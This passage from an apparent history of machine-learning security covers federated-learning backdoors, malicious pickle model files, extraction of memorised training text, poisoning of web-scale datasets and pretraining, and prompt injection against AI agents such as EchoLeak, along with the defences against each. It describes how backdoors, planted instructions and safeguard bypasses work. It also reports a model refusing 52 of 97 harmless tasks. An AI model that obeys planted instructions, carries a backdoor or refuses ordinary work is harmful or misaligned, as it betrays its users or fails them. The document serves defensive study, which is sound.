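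The attack works only if clients accept whatever weights the server sends. Valadi and colleagues note that clients can detect such tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients. A group of hospitals might do this, but phone owners would have to rely on software that usually comes from the company running the server.

### Masks that hide each update

The server needs only the sum of the updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed a protocol that reveals the sum but not the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own.

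Suppose phones A, B and C have the updates 5, 7 and 9, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. A and B agree on the number 30, A and C on 45, and B and C on 12.

| Phone | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 30 + 45 | 80 |
| B | 7 − 30 + 12 = −11 | 89 |
| C | 9 − 45 − 12 = −48 | 52 |

The numbers the server receives look random, but they add up to 221. The last two digits, 21, are the sum of the real updates.

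If phone C loses its connection before sending anything, the masks it shares with the other phones remain in their numbers and spoil the sum. Before sending their updates, the phones therefore split the secrets used to generate their masks into shares and distribute them, so that a large enough group can rebuild a missing phone's masks. But if C's update arrives late, after the others have helped the server rebuild C's masks, the server can read it. To prevent this, each phone adds a second, private mask to its update. The other phones will help the server remove either the shared masks or the private one for any given phone, but never both.

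With 1,024 phones and about a million numbers per update, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. The protocol tolerates up to a third of the phones dropping out. The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, which *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies as a major obstacle to using the protocol with very large groups.

Hiding the updates also makes it harder to notice a harmful one. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, describes how one participant can plant a backdoor in the shared model. Simply submitting a backdoored model achieves little, because averaging cancels most of the change, so the attacker exaggerates it. Suppose 100 phones have equal influence, a weight is currently 0.50, and the attacker wants it to be 0.80. If the attacker returns 0.80 and the others return about 0.50, the average is only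 0.503. If the attacker returns 30.5, the average is 0.80. A single round can be enough, and the attack works best late in training, when the other phones make only small changes.

A server with access to the separate updates would easily detect the 30.5. With secure aggregation it receives only the sum, and it may have no test data for checking the new model. *SAFELearning* (2021) proposes a way to detect backdoors while keeping secure aggregation. But even access to every update doesn't stop all backdoors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an attack in which several participants each plant a different piece of the trigger, which gets past averaging methods designed to resist harmful updates.

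### Computing on encrypted data

Secure aggregation protects data during training, but someone who queries a model on a company's server still has to send the company their input. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version, which offers no secrecy, encodes 3 as $2^3=8$ and 4 as $2^4=16$. Multiplying the codes gives $128=2^7$, the code for 7, so the server has added 3 and 4 without decoding them. Real schemes use codes that only the holder of a secret key can decode, and some can multiply the original numbers as well as add them.

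In CryptoNets, a system from 2016, a customer encrypts an image, a server runs a neural network on the encrypted numbers, and the customer decrypts the answer. The encryption supports only addition and multiplication, so the network has to replace other operations with approximations, such as squaring a number where an ordinary network would set negative values to zero.

The main drawback of homomorphic encryption is the amount of computation it requires. An encrypted number is much larger than the original, so every operation on it takes longer. Bonawitz and colleagues described the encryption-based alternatives to their masks as "very computationally expensive". Homomorphic encryption also hides data only from the server, as Zhu and colleagues pointed out for encrypted gradients, so it doesn't prevent model extraction or membership inference by a customer who can read the answers.

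### Model files that run code

Downloading a finished model avoids most of the cost of training. In 2017, one of the most popular sources was the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page linking to 39 models. Gu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could edit the page to add a backdoored model or redirect an existing link. Hashes would have let users check whether a file had changed, but 22 of the entries had none. One popular model didn't match its published hash, probably because its author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures, which let users verify who published a file but not whether the publisher is honest.

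A model file can also attack the computer that opens it. Many models written in Python are distributed as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. These instructions run when the file is loaded and can call almost any function on the computer, so a malicious file can install a program or steal passwords before the user has run the model. The model's weights may be good, so testing its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

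Hugging Face, now a central repository for shared models, has repeatedly had to deal with such files. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites press reports from 2024 of more than 100 malicious models on the site, and one from February 2025 of models that used damaged pickle files to avoid detection. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) explains that Hugging Face scans pickle files against lists of permitted and forbidden operations. These lists are never complete, so an attacker can look for a dangerous operation that nobody has listed. Scanners can also have bugs. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites a report that flaws in picklescan, a widely used scanner, let malicious models through.

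Researchers have therefore also tried to detect what a file does when it runs, which is harder to disguise than how it looks. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports finding four real malware samples with such a method, which the researchers reported to Hugging Face's security team. *PickleBall* (2025) presents a way to load pickle files more safely, which is useful because many existing models come only in that format.

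A more thorough solution is to use a format that can't contain instructions. A safetensors file, for example, has a short header that gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights as plain numbers. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory. This stops a weights file from running code, but the weights can still contain a backdoor. Models often come with configuration files and sometimes program code, which users have to check separately.

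## Memorised text and planted documents in language models, 2018–2026

A language model learns to continue text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The correct answer is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can use as much text as they can collect. OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, on 40 GB of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

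Language models trained on web text made two older problems worse: poisoned training data and leaks of private data. Nobody could vet that much text, and some of it came from pages that a stranger could edit or buy. The models also generated text, so they could repeat their training data word for word. Querying a classifier trained on hospital records might reveal that a patient was in the data, but a language model trained on the same records might print the patient's file.

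### Planting a secret and looking for it

In *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 MB of financial news, then trained a small network on this text to predict the next character. The network had about 600,000 weights, too few to store all the text. But when the researchers typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the network completed the number.

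They developed this into a test that a developer can run before releasing a model. The developer invents a sentence with a random part, such as "The random number is 281265017", adds it to the training data and trains the model as usual. The planted sentence is called a canary. The developer then ranks all the numbers that could have filled the gap by how probable the model makes them. If there are $|R|$ possible numbers and the planted one has rank $r$, its exposure is

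$$\text{exposure}=\log_2|R|-\log_2 r.$$

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so exposure is highest, at about 30, when the planted number ranks first. At rank 1,000, exposure would be about 20, and someone trying numbers in the model's order would find the planted one in 1,000 attempts, compared with an average of 500 million when guessing at random. In the experiment, the planted number ranked first. The model rated it about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

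An ordinary user might still never see the secret. After "The random number is", the model gave the highest probability to the digit 0, although the planted number began with 2. Exposure therefore measures the risk from a determined attacker who can see the model's probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google product trained on the emails of millions of users to suggest how to finish a sentence. They planted canaries between one and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace. Even with 10,000 copies, the exposure was only about 10, which put the canary in the top thousandth of comparable phrases but was far too low to extract it. In a much smaller translation system, four copies were enough for complete memorisation.

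Stopping training before the model overfitted did not prevent memorisation, which began early and in one experiment peaked just when the model performed best on new text. Other common ways of reducing overfitting did not prevent it either. Only training with differential privacy removed it completely, but this made the model somewhat less accurate. However, two models with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in how much they memorised, so a developer who runs the test can at least choose the one that memorised less. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants codes and applies the same formula to study what models memorise during fine-tuning.

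### Real text from GPT-2

A canary shows that a model can memorise an artificial secret, but many people doubted that large models memorised much real text. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on new text, and membership inference had worked best on models with a large gap between the two. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) argued in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model can heavily memorise a few examples even when the average gap is small.

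"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and searched it for passages that GPT-2 rated as far more probable than another language model did. Any language model gives a high probability to "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", so a high probability alone is weak evidence that a string was memorised. But if only one of the two models gives a high probability to a particular string of digits, that model's training data probably contained the string.

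The researchers used 18 variants of the method to pick 1,800 candidates, which they checked with OpenAI's help. More than 600 were exact copies of training text, including 67% of those picked by the best variant. The copies included news, computer code, chat logs and one person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied strings appeared in only one training document, though a document could repeat a string many times.

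The researchers chose GPT-2 because all of this text was already on the public web. They argued that a model repeating it could still harm people, because someone who posts a phone number as the contact for a software project hasn't agreed to have a chatbot give it to strangers. A model trained on private messages could do more harm.

### Size, repetition and the length of the prompt

The GPT-2 experiment found some memorised text but couldn't show how much there was. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured the amount in GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on a public 825 GB collection called the Pile. They gave the model a passage from the Pile without its last 50 tokens (about 25 words) and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched those tokens exactly.

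The largest model, with 6 billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training data by this measure. That is far more than anyone had extracted from GPT-2, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The 2022 test requires the text that comes before each passage, which an attacker looking for unknown secrets wouldn't have.

To find out what makes a passage likely to be memorised, Carlini and colleagues used a second sample with many long and heavily repeated passages. They found three trends:

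- **Size.** Each tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the memorised share by 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The more often a passage occurred in the training data, the more likely the model was to reproduce it. Models rarely did so with passages that occurred only a few times.
- **Prompt length.** With 50 tokens of preceding text, the largest model completed 33% of the passages. With 450 tokens it completed 65%.

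Larger models also predict unseen text better, which might have explained the first trend. To test this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Most of the difference must therefore come from memorisation.

Longer prompts extract more memorised text, so a company can make extraction harder by limiting how much text a user may submit. For the same reason, an auditor who tests a model only with short prompts will miss much of what it has memorised.

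### Removing duplicates

The second trend suggests that deleting repeated text before training would be an inexpensive defence. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained on such collections copied over 1% of their unprompted output from the training data. Models trained on the deduplicated text emitted memorised text a tenth as often. Unlike most defences in this history, deduplication also improved the models, which were at least as accurate and needed fewer training steps.

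Developers quickly adopted deduplication. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) lists GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 as the only larger models known to have skipped it, although some developers had not described their data well enough for anyone to tell. But models also memorise some passages that occur only a few times, and deduplication programs can miss copies that differ in formatting or wording.

Famous books are a good example, because they may appear on the web in many editions, excerpts and quotations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, which it would reproduce almost word for word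 when given the opening words. In copyright cases, this evidence contradicts both the claim that models store all their training books and the claim that they store none.

Companies that sell access to a chatbot can add safeguards, such as training it to refuse some requests. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) described an attack that got around this training in ChatGPT and, according to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), made it emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025. After they bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards, it produced entire books almost verbatim in some cases, with 95.8% of the text recovered in one example. The safeguards had made the text harder to extract but had not removed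 it from the model's weights.

### Was this document in the training data?

An author may want to know whether a developer trained a model on a particular text, even if the model can't recite it. This is called membership inference. The strongest attacks train many reference models for comparison, much as Shokri and colleagues did with shadow models. Doing this for a large language model is extremely expensive, so most researchers used attacks that needed less computation, and these did little better than random guessing.

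In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) ran the compute-intensive version of the attack. They attacked models with between 10 million and 1 billion weights and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens from C4. The attack worked, but under practical conditions its AUC stayed below 0.7. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would identify the training text less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

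I think this is weak evidence for anyone trying to prove that a developer used a particular document. It gives limited reassurance to people worried about exposure, since a few texts can still leak completely, as some did from GPT-2. If a model recites several pages of a book, that is much better evidence than any membership score that the book was in its training data.

### Language models with a privacy guarantee

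Differentially private gradient descent limits each example's effect on the weights and adds noise to obscure it, which gives a privacy guarantee that deduplication can't. For years developers of large language models avoided it because it made training slower and the models worse. Some used it only for fine-tuning on a customer's private data. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that calling such a model "private" gives a false sense of security, because the text used in its first and largest stage of training is still unprotected.

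VaultGemma is a Google model with 1 billion weights, trained with differential privacy from start to finish on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. Its developers acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without differential privacy, but they think the gap can be narrowed step by step. It is a seventieth of the size of the Llama model that had memorised whole books. Small models memorise less anyway, so the privacy method would not account for all of the difference in leakage between the two.

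Differential privacy's guarantee covers a single training example, but text from the web is often repeated. With ε at 1, adding or removing one example can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 2.7. If the same phone number occurs in ten examples, the limit rises to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which hardly protects it. Developers who use differential privacy therefore still need to remove duplicates.

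### Buying the pictures behind dead links

Unvetted data also made poisoning easier. Most research on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change part of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways an attacker could do this.

The first exploits datasets that contain links instead of files. LAION-400M, for example, lists the web addresses and captions of about 400 million images. Storing the images would have been expensive and might have infringed copyright, so users download them from the original websites. Some of those websites no longer exist, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Later users will then download these pictures with the original captions.

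The researchers estimated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. New datasets were also vulnerable. When COYO-700M was released in August 2022, after almost a year of collection, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

To check whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, but served no pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 LAION images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, which made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. They allowed a budget of $1,000 for this test because the attacker needs images with suitable captions.

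The second way exploits datasets built from copies of a website that are made at predictable times. Wikipedia's volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia publishes a full copy of itself twice a month, and language-model developers train on these copies. If someone vandalises an article just before the copying program reaches it, the bad text stays in that copy permanently. The program worked through the articles in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. They estimated that an attacker could get bad edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they did not account for the likelihood that Wikipedia would block someone who made so many.

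The fix for datasets of links is to publish a cryptographic hash of every image, so that the downloading program can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But websites often resize or compress images for innocent reasons, which also changes the hash. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hash. Checking hashes would have discarded 62% of the surviving images to exclude a handful of malicious ones, or perhaps none. When Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of a real attack in two of the datasets, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

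They suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order or holding each copy back for a day so that editors could correct it first. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original or editors.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker could control 0.01% of a dataset for $60. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of a model's training data. If so, larger language models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more documents to reach the same percentage.

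Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that makes good use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, for a range of 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

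The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor, as in *BadNets*, so that the model would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a few hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the model's output had clearly deteriorated.

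With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the number of such documents that would make up 0.1% of the training text, a share used in earlier research:

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
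|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model. If attackers had needed a fixed percentage of the training data, the largest model would have required almost 22 times as many documents as the smallest. A larger training set also draws on more websites, so an attacker has more places to put those 250 documents.

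Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution. I suspect the trigger's rarity matters too. It hardly ever occurs in clean text, so billions more clean tokens do little to change what the model has learned about it. The result is compatible with Kearns and Li's limit on learning from corrupted data. That limit concerns average error, and a model that fails only after a rare phrase is still accurate on average.

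The number of planted documents mattered more than their percentage of the training data in two further experiments. In the first, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

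These are good reasons not to treat a tiny percentage as harmless, but the experiments covered only simple behaviours and models of at most 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. The most important gap, which Souly and colleagues acknowledged, is that they did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the later training that makes a model a safe and useful assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened.

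### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Earlier evidence on survival was mixed. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, showed that backdoors can survive safety training and are more likely to do so in larger models. But Souly and colleagues noted that Hubinger's team had planted those backdoors by fine-tuning, not during pre-training. An outsider who can only post text on the web can't fine-tune the model. Another team found in 2024 that backdoors planted in pre-training could also survive, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports that this worked when as little as 0.01% to 0.1% of the data was poisoned, but the larger models in that study had trained on less text than is usual for their size.

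In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, reported on the whole process. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then gave the models three further stages of clean training to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent. The figures show how often at least one of 32 attempts at a task produced the command:

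| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did as well as clean agents on ordinary tests, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. The 92.7% figure counts any success in 32 attempts, which makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce it. But an agent in daily use makes many attempts, and the attacker may need only one to succeed.

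This experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for such a backdoor. The 0.1% came to roughly 500,000 short documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500 with the rare trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, in a single run at each level. A backdoor that has to survive later training and produce an exact command seems to need far more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish straight after pre-training. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grow.

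Clean fine-tuning weakens other kinds of poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% poison, the models chose the favoured company about 19 to 21 percentage points more often than clean models. After clean fine-tuning, the difference was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, so larger models recovered better here. The two papers are hard to compare because this one measured a general preference, while the other measured a specific response to a trigger, with 32 chances to produce it. I wouldn't conclude from either that size by itself makes a model safer or more vulnerable.

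### Getting past the filters

Developers don't train on everything they find on the web. They extract the main text from each page and discard pages that look like spam, are in the wrong language or read badly. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text posted as a comment on a web page would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of a large sample of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text, and 5.5% of those ended up on pages that passed every filter. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

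$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or 0.13%. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for a program that posts comments automatically. The true number may be higher, since the researchers posted nothing on real websites and many sites block such programs. They also tested only one developer's filters. The same analysis showed that advertisements would not work, because their text doesn't appear in the version of the page that crawlers save.

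Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, trust pages less if anyone can post on them without logging in, and compare successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In the researchers' tests, rewriting removed gibberish like that in the 250-document experiment, but about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies survived.

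If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, a filter has to remove nearly every poisoned document. A filter that catches 90% of them still leaves 250 out of 2,500, so the attacker only has to plant ten times as many. Filtering spam is much easier, because a developer who misses a tenth of it still gets a good model. Hu and colleagues therefore think it more practical to check an agent's commands before it runs them than to rely on clean training data.

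## Prompt injection and AI agents, 2022–2026

A document planted in the training data has to get past the developer's filters, and its effect has to survive later training, before it can influence an agent. An attacker who can get the finished model to read their text may be able to avoid both obstacles. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, and the models often follow instructions from the wrong person.

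In 2022 programmers who built applications on OpenAI's GPT-3 usually joined their own instruction (for example, to translate what follows into French) to whatever the user had typed. On 11 September Riley Goodside posted examples in which the user's text contained a new instruction, and GPT-3 followed it instead of translating it. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the weakness prompt injection, after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Later that week a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and users quickly got it to reveal its instructions and make threats. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection.

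### Commands and values

Many websites store records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a page has a box for a customer's name, and the website pastes whatever is typed there into a command that looks up the customer's record. If a visitor types a piece of SQL instead of a name, nothing in the command marks which part the programmer wrote, so the database may run the visitor's SQL too. The visitor could then copy or delete every record.

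Programmers solved this with parameterised queries. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it, such as "find the customer called ___", and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name to look up, even if it looks like a command. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites, according to David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

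A language model has no equivalent of the blank. It receives a single list of tokens, $t_1,\dots,t_k$, and computes

$$P(t_{k+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

for every possible next token. The first 50 tokens might be the developer's instruction and the next 400 an email, but the same weights process all 450, and any of them can affect the answer. The developer can put markers around the email, but the markers are tokens too, and the model may or may not take account of them. Willison had hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. OpenAI already offered one, and it had the same weakness. By April 2023 he thought this solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the existing design of language models.

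David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, concluded that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. He compared the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he called language models "inherently confusable".

### Instructions in web pages and emails

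In Goodside's examples, the user attacked the application, which is direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described an indirect form, in which an outsider plants the instruction in something the model will read while working for somebody else. A job applicant could, for example, hide a line in their CV that tells a recruiter's software to recommend them. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page a user had open, and the paper showed that text hidden from the user on that page could change what the chatbot did.

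They listed many possible consequences. An assistant might give away private data, recommend a fraudulent website or summarise a document falsely. An assistant that could read and send email might copy the planted instruction into its own messages, spreading it from inbox to inbox like a computer worm. If an assistant saved the instruction in its long-term memory, the attack could continue in later conversations.

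In January 2025 the security company Aim Security privately told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that an outsider could send an employee a single email that would make Copilot send the outsider confidential information when it later read the email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no customer who had been attacked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

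Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real exploit of its kind is true only of attacks that need no click. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product that could leak a user's inbox if the user clicked a link. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. In June 2025 researchers reported ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in early August. Deep Research ran on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data might never have passed through the victim's computer, where their employer could have noticed it leaving.

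Researchers found all three flaws before any known attacker used them, but there is some evidence that attackers are trying the technique. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, a sponsored article from 2026, cites a Google study of public web pages that found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempts to steal data. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security vendor Forcepoint found ten planted instructions on live pages. One was meant to make an agent pay somebody $5,000, and another to make it delete files. These findings show what attackers want but not how often they succeed, and the SC Media article still described the threat as mostly theoretical.

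### Three conditions for a leak

Suppose Alice has an AI assistant that can read all her incoming email, open her company's contracts and send messages. A stranger emails her an instruction to forward the contracts to an outside address. When Alice asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant reads the stranger's email and may use her permissions to follow the instruction.

The theft needs access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Alice's company can stop the leak by removing any one of them:

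- If the assistant can't open the contracts or anything else confidential, it has nothing to leak.
- If it reads only text that Alice and her colleagues wrote, the stranger's instruction never reaches it.
- If it can't send anything outside the company, the contracts stay inside, even if the assistant follows the instruction.

The company has to apply the third remedy strictly, because an assistant that can't send email may still be able to open a web address, and the request for that address can carry data.

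Under Meta's proposed "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of these properties in any session that doesn't require a person's approval. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher, called this a helpful rule of thumb in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, but warned that some attacks work with only two. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hostile email makes an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary. No information leaves the inbox, but the user misses the deadline.

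The rule also makes assistants much less useful. People want an assistant that can read their files, look things up and act on what it finds, which requires all three properties. David C mentions a less drastic version, in which a model reading somebody's text has only that person's permissions. Alice's assistant would lose access to the contracts while it was reading the stranger's email.

### Training models to rank their instructions

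Companies that want to keep all three properties need another defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides the options into changing the model's training, treating the text it receives, and adding restrictions in the software around it.

In the first approach, the developer trains the model on examples in which instructions from different sources conflict. The model learns to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user, and to treat the contents of emails and web pages as information. Like adversarially trained image classifiers, a model that resists known attacks may still fail against new ones.

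Dziemian and colleagues tested how well 13 leading models resisted such attacks in a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's score on difficult science questions was not clearly related to how often attacks on it succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85%, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than the model's general ability.

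Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so these rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve in a single attempt. But even 0.5% is a lot for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents, if many of them are hostile. Attackers also broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios. Attacks that worked on it were especially effective against the other models, succeeding 44% to 81% of the time.

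An attacker who can try repeatedly has a better chance. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an older test, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

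Training adds no extra step when the model is in use, but a cautious model may refuse legitimate work. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues. They suspected that the model associated the test environment with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in normal use.

### Filtering and marking text

The second approach screens or marks text before the model reads it, without changing the model itself. A filter, usually another trained model, looks for planted instructions and removes or blocks them. Or the application can mark outside text so that the main model is more likely to treat it as data. Both methods are easy to add to an existing product, but they rely on a model to judge correctly. Microsoft already had a filter for planted instructions when Aim Security found EchoLeak, and the attack email got past it.

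A small filter can miss an instruction that the main model can interpret. A filter as capable as the main model catches more, but it makes every request slower and more expensive, as Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* points out. Adaptive testing in 2025 defeated most published filters and similar defences, including some previously reported to have blocked every attack.

Filters can still reduce risk when combined with other defences. Anthropic published tests of several Claude models in the July 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5. The table shows the share of individual attempts that succeeded when the models used extended reasoning:

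| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer's screen | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Using a web browser | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The first two columns differ because of the model, and the last two because of the safeguards. For code and computer use, the safeguard was a filter on incoming text. In the browser test, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocked dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both.

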